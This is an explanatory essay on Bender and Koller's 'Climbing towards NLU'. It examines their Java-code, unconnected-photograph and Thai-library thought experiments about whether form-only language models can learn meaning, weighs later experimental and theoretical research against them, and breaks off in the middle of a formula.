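# The Java, Photograph and Child-Language Arguments in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU"

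## What did Bender and Koller argue, and why did they add scenarios beyond the octopus?

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is a position paper by Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. NLU stands for natural language understanding, the attempt to make machines understand human language. Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won the prize for the best paper on that year's theme. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" here means that their argument rests on what such a system receives in training, regardless of its scores.

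Bender and Koller had in mind BERT, which Google released in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2. BERT's developers hid words in a text and trained the model to fill them in, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word. Such models then did well on tasks that seem to require understanding meaning, like answering questions about a passage, and people began to describe the models as understanding language. BERT's developers wrote of training "a model that understands sentence relationships". In a blog post, Google credited BERT with understanding the intent behind a search.

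Bender and Koller considered this overclaiming, and some experiments supported them. BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of argument reasoning, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added altered examples so that particular words no longer indicated the right answers. That result covered only one model on one test, and a later model might do better, so Bender and Koller wanted an argument that would apply to every system of the kind. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she had repeatedly been having the same dispute on Twitter and that Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to end it, but that the dispute continued anyway.

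Bender and Koller's thesis is narrower than the public debate about it. By "language model" they mean any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its design and whether the strings are characters, words or sentences. "Form-only learner" is a safer name today, because developers also train many current models on images, human ratings or the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text with grounding, meaning some connection to things outside language. They also exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension exercises, since those exercises specify how one piece of text relates to another.

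### Form, intent and standing meaning

In the paper, form means any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as passing on a fact, getting somebody to do something or just being sociable. An intent always concerns something outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary.

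Bender and Koller then define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of natural language expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I contains every pair of an expression and an intent. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i. On this definition, understanding an utterance means getting from e to i.

A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, is specific to a linguistic system such as English and links expressions to their standing meanings (S). A standing meaning, also called a conventional meaning, is what an expression contributes in every context of use. Semanticists disagree about what standing meanings look like, and Bender and Koller take no side. They require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. C therefore connects language to something outside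 it, as M does.

In the talk *How to make ends meet*, Bender (2018) explains the difference with the question "Is it raining?" C pairs the question with the same standing meaning each time, which is that the speaker is asking whether rain is falling at that place and time. M pairs it with many intents. Someone at the front door may want to know whether to take an umbrella, while a father with washing on the line may want his son to bring it in. The speaker begins with the intent and picks a sentence whose standing meaning suits it. The listener recovers the standing meaning from the sentence, then has to work out the intent from the situation and what they know of the speaker.

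That last step is a guess, and it can be wrong. In Bender's dialogue, the other person answers "Yes", the asker concludes that an umbrella must be advisable, and the other person replies, "I didn't say that." They can disown the advice about the umbrella but not the claim about rain, because they publicly committed themselves to that claim by answering "Yes".

A form-only learner sees a great many expressions from E, in their natural order, but never the intents paired with them. Bender and Koller describe the messages people exchange as a projection of their intents, through the meaning relation, into forms, so the patterns in text still reflect what the writers wanted to get across. But they deny that a learner could recover those intents from the forms alone.

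### The octopus and the narrower cases

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

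The bear scenario tests too much at once. To help A, the octopus would have to know what "bear" and "stick" refer to, and it would also have to invent a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the task takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as the mapping from words to things, so the octopus might fail because it lacks practical ingenuity. People at the conference raised versions of this worry, as Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, recorded in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). They asked what would happen if B had never heard of bears either, and whether real people aren't sometimes vague and unhelpful.

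The paper's next section responds with two "more constrained" thought experiments meant to isolate the learning of the meaning relation. In one, a system trained only on Java source code has to produce the output of a program. In the other, a system trained on English text and, separately, on photographs with no links to the text has to answer questions about a photograph. Neither task requires the system to be inventive or give good advice. The Java task is simpler still, because a program's behavior depends little on the circumstances in which someone runs it, so standing meaning and intent are nearly the same.

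In both cases, Bender and Koller specify the training data exactly, set a test that requires the meaning relation, and then ask what the data lacked. They allow any type of model and any amount of training, so poor design or too little text can't explain the failure.

Bender and Koller admit that the tests are "ridiculous" and that it seems "patently unfair" to set them. They gave this admission its own slide at the conference, and Bender later reused the slide in a University of Washington course lecture, *Neural language models*. Its heading is "That's not fair!", and below it is the reply "Of course not!", followed by the remark that the interesting thing is what makes the test unfair. Anyone who objects that source code alone could never teach a system to run programs concedes that the code leaves something out. Bender and Koller say the Java data leaves out what the machine is supposed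 to do, given the code, and the English data leaves out any sign of which things in the world a speaker is referring to. They conclude that what is missing is meaning, since a system that had learned the meaning of Java would know how to execute it.

The talk ran in a different order from the paper. Java came first, followed by the question of what would happen with "a more intelligent and motivated learner", and then the octopus. This order makes it clearer how each scenario addresses a doubt about the other. Someone who suspects that only a dim learner would fail the Java test can look to the octopus, which is brilliant. The Java test involves no emergency, so it addresses the suspicion that the octopus merely lacks experience with emergencies.

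None of the scenarios provides an observation. Nobody in the paper trains the Java system or the photograph system. Instead, readers look at the description of the training data, agree that it lacks the necessary information, and conclude that the systems would fail. They agree easily, perhaps too easily, given that they are judging what enormous collections of text contain.

Bender later developed a related scenario, set in the National Library of Thailand, in which a person tries to learn an unknown language from its books. It does not appear in the paper, which has only a sentence on a similar point by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that someone who knows no Chinese could not learn the language from a Chinese dictionary alone. Bender lists the library scenario as a "2023 update" to the octopus test in slides for a subsequent talk, and the Observational Epidemiology blog post *Trip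 to the library* (2025) contains long extracts from it. The paper also includes a short review of research on how children learn language, which Bender and Koller use to argue against the belief that children can acquire a language just by listening.

### Two claims

Bender and Koller make two claims that are easily confused. The first, about information, is that form alone contains too little signal for a system to learn either M or C. The second, about behavior, is that a form-only learner "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They derive the second from the first because they think a learner that cannot connect its utterances to the world will sooner or later use language differently from someone who can.

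The claim about behavior sets Bender and Koller apart from the philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 Chinese Room argument people often compare with the octopus. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules in books. He assumed that the answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's and argued that there would still be no understanding in the room. Bender and Koller expect a form-only learner's answers to reveal that it lacks understanding. In a conference chat that Michael preserved in part, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a learner.

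The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to test. Bender and Koller claim that some test would reveal the model's lack of understanding, but they don't specify which, so passing any particular test doesn't refute them. Michael adds a restriction they leave implicit, that the test must be about handling language. Without it, the claim would be trivially true, since a text-only model can't take pictures as input and so couldn't show that it understands them.

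When Bender and Koller made a prediction about a specific task, it proved wrong. In an appendix they gave GPT-2 simple arithmetic problems, which it got wrong or failed to answer, and they judged such arithmetic to be beyond "any pure LM". Within weeks the blogger Gwern Branwen gave the same problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, which solved them. With some coaxing it also produced reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites later work in which small models learned to add integers, and he traces the mistaken prediction to a gap in the argument. Bender and Koller had reasoned that, because people keep forming new intents, a learner without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a learner biased toward simple explanations could instead find the rule that generates the data.

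GPT-2's failures are weak evidence too. Michael points out that its developers trained it to continue web text plausibly, and plausible web text contains many wrong sums and plenty of bad advice. When such a model gives a false answer, it may lack the relevant ability, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it.

For these reasons Michael reads the scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". He thinks they are meant to show readers what B has and the octopus lacks, and should not be used to score a model. Bender's own comment in the chat supports this reading. She wrote that the purpose was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", where O is the octopus. She also read a draft of Michael's essay and corrected some misunderstandings. The essay was still critical of the paper. Michael told Quanta Magazine years later that he had written a "takedown" and that between the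 lines he was "eviscerating" the paper.

This reading seems right, and it suits the Java and photograph cases even better than the octopus, because there Bender and Koller say outright that they are not interested in the tasks' impossibility. But if GPT-3's success with the bear doesn't count against the thesis, then GPT-2's failure in the same situation ("You're not going to get away with this!") doesn't count for it, as Michael also warns. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim about information.

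That claim needs more support than the absence of intents and standing meanings from the training data, because statistical methods often recover things that never appear in their data. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, which explains a series of observations by a chain of unseen states. A learner can sometimes reconstruct those states from the observations alone, and would then need only a little outside help to find out which state is which. He concedes that this learner starts from a very strong assumption, that such a chain exists. Still, Bender and Koller would have to show that the patterns in the forms leave the missing half of the pairs undetermined, even for a learner that begins with sensible assumptions. This is easiest to check for Java, where the missing half is exact, since it is the output that a program gives for each input.

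## Can a system learn what Java programs do by reading only their code?

Bender and Koller imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without a compiler (the program that translates source code for a machine), bytecode (the compiler's output), or sample inputs and outputs for any specific program. After training, someone asks the model to execute a program and expects the correct output.

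The meaning relation for Java is

J ⊆ E × I

E is the set of Java programs, and I contains functions from inputs to outputs. J pairs each program with the function it computes on the Java Virtual Machine, the software that runs compiled Java. For example, J pairs a method `addTwo`, whose only line is `return a + 2;`, with the function that maps 3 to 5, 10 to 12 and so on. The model is trained only on the programs, not on the functions paired with them. It can learn that a semicolon tends to follow the 2, but the characters `a + 2` don't contain the number 5 or any instructions for computing it.

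Because a program's behavior depends so little on circumstances, the right answer is beyond dispute: anyone can run the program and compare.

### The unit-test objection

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which programmers write to check that other code works. A test for the method above might read `assertEquals(5, addTwo(3))`, which gives a sample input and its output in ordinary Java. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example in Python: `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so a model that reads many such lines could learn what assigning a value does.

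Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from code that includes unit tests. But they say that its developer would have to give it "the ability to identify and interpret unit tests", and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

This reply fits badly with the scenario, in which a model reads all the Java on GitHub but gets no sample inputs and outputs. Tests are well-formed Java, so the model would read them too. Deleting the tests wouldn't fully solve the problem, because comments can also state results. For example, a programmer may write `// 86400` next to `60 * 60 * 24`.

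Calling the tests grounding also narrows the thesis. A model learns to predict tests in the same way as any other string. If tests count as grounding, then a system trained only to predict strings can have some grounding, and the thesis covers only text stripped of all such clues. To avoid this conclusion, Bender and Koller need learners to be unable to use the clues without a built-in ability to read them. Researchers have since examined whether this is true with proofs and experiments.

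### What assertions could teach at best

Merrill and colleagues gave their learner the most generous supply of tests they could. Their "assertion oracle" is an imaginary device that reports whether any two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The double brackets stand for an expression's value, and the context is the text to its left and right. The learner can query the oracle any finite number of times while it builds a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which has no access to the oracle, then uses two of these representations to decide whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If the second procedure is always right, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language.

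Theorem 1 shows that emulation always succeeds for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because `2+6` is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle about whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the target's representation. For both `2+2` and `3+1`, the first match is `4`, so they get the same representation. The search always ends because the list contains the target.

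Java and Python are not strongly transparent, because the value of an expression can depend on its context. For example, `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`. Merrill and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that emulation can become impossible when values depend on context. Their proof uses a family of small languages based on Python. Each program contains a number n and a function that returns whether n is less than M. M is the same in every program of a given language and can be infinite, but the learner doesn't know its value. The learner must tell when the function has the same value as `True`.

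Suppose the learner queries the oracle for n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and finds each time that the function equals `True`. M could be infinite, in which case the function returns `True` for n = 1,001, or it could be 1,001, in which case the function returns `False`. More queries don't help, because M could always be one more than the largest n the learner has tried. After any finite number of queries, the learner has the same representations for both languages, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

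The proof depends heavily on requiring that the learner never make a mistake, however large n gets. Merrill and colleagues themselves note that if n has an upper limit, a binary search will find M, because each query halves the range of possible values. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at about 2.1 billion, so roughly 31 queries would be enough.

A more serious problem with using Theorem 2 to support Bender and Koller is that running the programs wouldn't reveal M either. They print only `True` or `False`, so someone who ran a thousand of them would learn no more than the oracle reveals, and still couldn't rule out a larger M. The learner fails because it has to infer a general rule from a finite number of cases, and a learner with grounding has to do that too.

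### Models that learned from equations and examples

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained models from scratch on text alone, with no oracle to answer queries. The text was in a small logical language made up of T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". It consisted of about 819 million equations between sentences with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". No equation had a bare T or F on one side, so the text never directly stated a sentence's value. A model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 then evaluated new sentences with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

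Nobody had equipped this model to interpret the equals sign, but its training text did have to show how the sign behaves. Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to judge from the model's internal representations whether two sentences had the same value. The classifier was right 98.8% of the time, but its accuracy fell to chance when they left equations of the form a = a out of the model's training text. Programmers have little reason to write tests like `assertEquals(5, 5)`, so the tests on GitHub may be harder to learn from than these equations.

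Models also did worse when a symbol's meaning depended on context, as Theorem 2 would suggest. When Wu and colleagues changed the language so that "not" could flip the meaning of T or F elsewhere in a sentence, the model's average accuracy at evaluating sentences fell from 97% to 91% and became much less stable. The accuracy of a model trained like BERT, by filling in hidden symbols, fell from 95% to chance.

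The logical language also shows that Bender and Koller's claim about information can hold where their claim about behavior fails. A reader who took T to mean false, F to mean true, ∧ to mean "or" and ∨ to mean "and" would accept exactly the same equations as everybody else. Nobody can tell from the training text which reading is right, so to that extent the text lacks information about meaning. But both readings give the same string as the answer, so a test that checks only strings can't detect the wrong one. The Java test checks only strings whenever a program's output is text.

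Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, came closer to real programming by using Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands each, and before each program they placed five input grids and the five grids it produced from them. A 350-million-parameter model learned to predict this text one token (a small chunk of text) at a time. It then wrote programs for 10,000 new sets of grids, and 92.4% of them were correct.

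The training text showed the grids before and after each program but not the states in between. To test whether the model tracked those states anyway, Jin and Rinard trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity as it wrote each command. The probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%.

The probe could have reached that score even if the model stored only a list of the commands so far, by learning to simulate the robot from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that `turnRight`, for instance, moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the resulting states in the original activity. If the activity contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.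 But the most powerful probe's score fell to 76.1%, and a simpler probe's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. So the model did represent something of what the commands do, although the small drop for the most powerful probe suggests that it could compute much of the robot's state from the commands itself.

Jin and Rinard present their result as evidence against the reply to the unit-test objection, and it is good evidence, because their model learned from inputs and outputs without any built-in ability to interpret them. But the result doesn't test the Java scenario itself, because every program came with five input-output examples, which Bender and Koller exclude. The examples were also much tidier than real unit tests, since they were always correct and always came directly before the program they described. The programs themselves had no loops or conditions.

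### Asking large models to execute programs

Large commercial models can now do what the Java test requires, at least with short programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict the final value of every variable in programs written in a simplified version of C. Without any description of the language's rules, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got all 162 human-written programs right, even though the researchers had replaced informative variable names with random strings.

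The model also gave the right answer for 57% of the programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random valid programs. Half of these programs were about 800 lines or longer. The model can't have remembered the answers from its training text, because the researchers had generated the programs for the benchmark.

Thimmaiah and colleagues then gave the models formal rules that define the language one small step at a time. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. The table gives the percentage of final states that three of the models predicted correctly with these rules.

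| Model | Human-written, normal | Human-written, swapped | Fuzzer, normal | Fuzzer, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 55 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 69 | 39 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on habits from training instead of the rules they are given. That seems right for QwQ 32B, an open model from Alibaba, but it's a poor reason to think that QwQ never learned what `+` means. A Java programmer who keeps adding after being told that `+` now subtracts does so because they know the normal meaning so well. When the researchers replaced the operators with symbols from a rare ancient script, leaving no habit to overcome, QwQ still got 86% of the human-written programs right.

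Length could explain some of the failures, since one mistake in a long calculation makes the final state wrong. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, a follow-up by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), therefore tested only whether models could predict if a program would run or break a rule and, if it broke one, which rule. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest open models tested, scored 98% on human-written programs with the normal step-by-step rules and 71% with swapped operators. On fuzzer programs, it scored 90% and 57%. So changing the operators' meanings lowered accuracy even when the model didn't have to write a long answer. The scoring was strict, though. In a five-line program, the same model correctly spotted a division by zero in a remainder calculation, but its answer counted as a failure because it cited the wrong rule number.

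Both benchmarks leave out the leading models of late 2026, which probably do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't refute Bender and Koller's premise, because large models are trained on far more than source code. Their training data includes manuals that explain what `+` does, tutorials that print a program's output below it, and forum posts in which people discuss why they got 4 instead of 5. In the Java scenario's terms, such text includes samples of both halves of J. The models' success shows that a model can learn to execute code from this mixture, but not how much it would have learned from the code alone.

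### Training on execution itself

Some developers now include records of program execution in the training data. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions, recorded the local variables at each step, and used these records as part of the training data. For a Python version of `addTwo` with the input 3, such a record would show that `a` is 3 and that the function returns 5. The team also rewarded the model when programs it wrote passed their tests. The model scored 94.3% on CruxEval, a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions.

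Meta's team thinks that ordinary training on code is not enough, because a model has to learn "not just what code *looks like* but what it *does* when executed". This is a practical claim about how to train a good programming model, though it resembles Bender and Koller's argument. A high score after training on execution records doesn't show that a model trained without them would fail.

Training on execution does not produce a perfect interpreter either. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, had Meta's model write out every step of a program and found that it got 85% of the CruxEval problems right. Text strings made up 46% of the required outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to how the model splits text into tokens. For example, the characters `-.` form one token on their own, but that token does not occur in `a-.-.b`, so the model failed to split the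 string there.

Long programs caused a different problem. Rahmani gave the model sequences of up to 128 commands that shuffled the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model got 90% of the final states right even after 128 steps. It could work out what each command did but failed to keep track of which came next. A model can therefore fail an execution test even when its training included what Bender and Koller say is missing from code, so such a failure is weak evidence for their explanation.

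None of these experiments directly tested the Java scenario, which would require training a model on code without tests, comments or printed results. The logic equations come closest, but each equates two expressions, and a direct test would have to remove such clues. Stripped code would still contain some hints. Programmers check that a number isn't zero before dividing by it, and they read `a[i]` and then `a[i + 1]` when going through a list. A learner might get quite far with such patterns. Still, Bender and Koller's intuition is most plausible for stripped code, because without equations or results, little connects `3 + 2` with `5`.

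## Can a system learn what words refer to from text alone, or from text and unconnected photos?

Bender and Koller's English scenario gives the system more to learn from than the Java one does. A language model trains on English text and also gets a very large collection of unlabeled photographs, none of them connected to the text. It may train on the photographs in any way that involves only images. Then someone shows it a photograph and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Or they tell it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask what is cute.

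The octopus has never seen a dog, but a system trained on text and unconnected photos may have processed a million pictures of dogs and many sentences containing the word "dog". It lacks only the connection between the word and the animals in the pictures, so a lack of visual input can't explain its failure to learn what the word refers to.

Bender and Koller accept that models learn from text which words are similar, but they say that such similarities "don't in themselves connect any of those words to the world". But a system given both text and unconnected photos can also learn which photos are similar. Whether the two sets of similarities together could connect words to the world is an empirical question that researchers have started to answer.

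### Learning a language from its books

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each string of characters leads only to other strings of characters. He thought a person might manage this with Chinese as a second language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but only because they could draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought nobody could learn a first language this way.

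Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, replaces the dictionary with the whole National Library of Thailand, with every document containing pictures or text in another language removed. She asks whether a reader with unlimited time but nobody to talk to could learn Thai there.

People suggest looking for an illustrated encyclopedia, or for scientific articles that contain some English words, but Bender has removed those. They also suggest finding a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well. This could work, but the reader would be using their memory of the other version. Another idea is to look for very common sequences of characters and conclude that these are function morphemes, small grammatical pieces such as "the" or "-ing" in English. Bender replies that only strategies that bring in outside information work. That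 seems right even for the last idea, because counting shows only which sequences are common, and the reader needs to know already that languages tend to have function morphemes.

A few words are exceptions because they refer to things the library does contain. If the books have page numbers in Thai numerals, a reader could work out the numerals from the order of the pages, but this wouldn't help with the words for dogs or rain.

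The library example is persuasive because people can imagine themselves failing there, but a human reader is a poor stand-in for a learning system. A computer can track how often every Thai word occurs near every other word in a million books, which no person can do. The human reader also has a lifetime of experience that a form-only learner lacks. A person might therefore fail because of limited memory or succeed because of prior knowledge, and we could learn little about the computer from either result.

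In unsupervised translation, a computer learns to translate without any translated examples, which a person can't do. Language models represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar words close together. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) recount in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that researchers could line up the maps of two languages by rotating one of them, and could find the right rotation without any translated words. This was enough to translate words and later sentences. Bender and Koller concede that such translation is possible.

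A program with the library's books and plenty of English text might therefore translate much of the Thai. Bender's reply would still apply, because the English is outside information. And a program that knows English only as form would only have connected Thai forms to English ones. But the second map could come from photographs instead of a language.

### Matching words to pictures by distance

Suppose a text model places "dog" and "cat" 2 apart, "dog" and "truck" 3 apart, and "cat" and "truck" 4 apart. An image model has sorted photographs into three clusters without being told what any of them shows. Clusters A and B are 4 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. Only one of the six ways to assign the words to the clusters preserves all the distances: A is "truck", B is "cat" and C is "dog".

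This depends on the distances being uneven. If all three were equal, all six assignments would fit and the system could only guess. If "dog" and "cat" were both 4 away from "truck", two assignments would fit, and the system could identify the truck cluster but not which of the other two showed dogs. Even a unique fit can be wrong, because the method assumes that words and pictures of the same things have similar patterns of distances.

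Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this assumption on ten everyday categories, such as cats and airplanes. For each category, they averaged an image model's representations of the photographs, and separately averaged a language model's representations of short texts naming the category. They then searched all 3.6 million possible matchings for the one in which the distances between categories in the image model best agreed with those in the language model. The best image model, DINOv2, had learned from unlabeled images. With it, the search correctly named up to 80% of the categories in one photo collection and 100% in another. Random matching gets 10% right on average.

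These results relied on category labels, which the researchers used to sort the photographs before averaging them. *RankAlign* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes this as matching with "known within-modality groups". The system also got a list of the ten names, so it didn't have to pick them out from all the words of English. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues picked categories whose distances already agreed well under the correct matching, so their results show that some larger sets can be matched, but not that a typical set can.

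They also tried the ten categories with the photographs grouped by a standard clustering method instead of by their labels. The best combination of models named 51.1% of the photographs correctly. The same image model with a different language model got 37.3%.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works with less help. It starts with a set of photographs and a separate set of captions, none of which describe those photographs. The program groups each set into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by the distances between them, as in the example above. It uses this rough matching to rotate one map onto the other. Then it pairs photographs with the nearest captions, adjusts the rotation to fit these pairs, and repeats the process 100 times.

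This raised accuracy on the ten categories from 37.3% to 69.1% for the combination of models just mentioned. The average over all the combinations the researchers tried was 47.4%. The system usually got the type of scene and the broad kind of object right, but not the details. When the researchers tested it on new photographs, it placed an average of 15% of captions closer to each photograph than the true caption, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text.

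The method can also fail badly without any obvious sign. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 21 combinations of image and text models, five times each. They counted a run as a failure if more than 5% of captions came out closer to a photograph than the true one, and 68 of the 105 runs failed. The score the method is meant to maximize could be high even when the matches were wrong, so without captioned photographs the mistake might go undetected. When they pooled the maps of several image models and several text models before matching them, no runs failed, but the system still averaged only 19.6% on ten image classification tests.

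Part of this difficulty is mathematical. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, image and text models trained separately arrive at the same map except for a rotation. They also prove that the averages and correlations of unpaired data aren't enough to determine that rotation. By those measures, each map is like a perfectly round cloud that looks the same however one turns it, which is the same problem as with the three equal distances. To find the rotation, the system has to rely on finer irregularities in the cloud or on a few photographs with captions.

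Their theorem also requires the text model to be trained to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. A model trained this way beat the language models used in earlier tests of matching without image-text pairs. On a test with 100 categories, the right one was among its top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 56% for the best earlier result. But someone had to tell the model which descriptions belonged to the same scene, which ordinary text doesn't do. Bender and Koller could reasonably call this partial grounding, as they do with unit tests. Models trained to predict the next word can develop a similar map, but Balestriero and LeCun found that such a model needed 42 times as many training samples to match images equally well.

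Researchers disagree about why maps of words and maps of pictures are similar. Some think that large models converge on a representation of reality itself, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey the evidence and accept that the maps share a structure, but they reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might come from the way human brains process information, from conditions on Earth, or from the algorithms that make the maps. Some evidence supports the last possibility. Schnaus and colleagues (2025) report that even untrained networks produced distances that agreed better under the correct matching than under a shuffled one. For the photograph scenario, it matters little why the maps are similar, as long as the similarity leads to the right matches.

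The matching experiments count strongly against the photograph scenario, which Bender and Koller present as a case where the training data gives no way to learn what words refer to. The experiments show that a system can link many words to the right kind of picture without being given any matched pairs. The matching procedure does assume that the two maps have a similar shape, but every learner needs some assumptions, and this one doesn't specify what any particular word refers to.

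The experiments still fall some way short of the scenario. The captions they match to photographs describe visible things, but much of the text on the web does not, as Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues point out. Naming what a photograph shows is also much easier than counting the jumping dogs in it, since "jumping" and "how many" don't correspond to clusters of similar pictures, and none of the experiments tested that harder task. A learner with only text has no pictures to match with its words, so the results have little bearing on Harnad's dictionary and Bender's library. They do suggest that a text-only learner may already have much of the structure it would need to connect words to things if someone later gave it a camera.

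### Does meaning require a link to pictures?

Some critics think the photograph test checks for the wrong thing. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. Nobody has ever seen a unicorn, but people understand the word because they know that a unicorn looks like a horse, has one horn and doesn't exist. On this view, we can find out whether a model has grasped a meaning only by examining how its internal states relate to each other. Its training data can't tell us, so Bender and Koller would be wrong to reason from what the data lacks.

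Bender and Koller can answer this because their definition of meaning also covers intents about imaginary things. A model could know how "unicorn" relates to "horse" and "horn" and still be unable to connect the word to any such intent. This answer is consistent, but it makes the disagreement partly about what to call "meaning". Conceptual roles also matter more than the answer suggests, because the matching experiments use this kind of relation between words to find out what the words refer to.

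In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition that explains reference by a speaker's connections to other speakers. Saul Kripke, who worked in this tradition, pointed out that many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, since the model got them from people whose words refer.

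A model that inherits the name "Peano" may well produce sentences that are about Peano. But it could do so without being able to work out whom they are about, so inheriting a word doesn't guarantee understanding in Bender and Koller's sense.

The inherited-reference argument shows that the photograph test can be too strict for a single word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, so he would have failed a test with a photograph of an elm, but nobody concluded that he didn't understand the word "elm". His example doesn't extend to a speaker who would fail with nearly every word, which is the kind of learner Bender and Koller have in mind.

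### How much intent a single utterance contains

A learner that knew what every word refers to would still sometimes have to guess what a speaker wants. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate how good that guess can be. In their notation, M is the meaning that a speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. These letters don't stand for Bender and Koller's relations M and C. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once the utterance is known has two parts:

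H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when the listener knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance.

Suppose a colleague sends the message "It's ready", which is equally likely to be about lunch, a report, a repaired car or a test result. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information, so H(M | U) = 2. If the situation always makes the meaning clear, then H(M | U, C) = 0 and the context supplies all 2 bits. Someone who sees only the message will be right a quarter of the time, however much text they have read.

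Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem turns this into a general ceiling on p, the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

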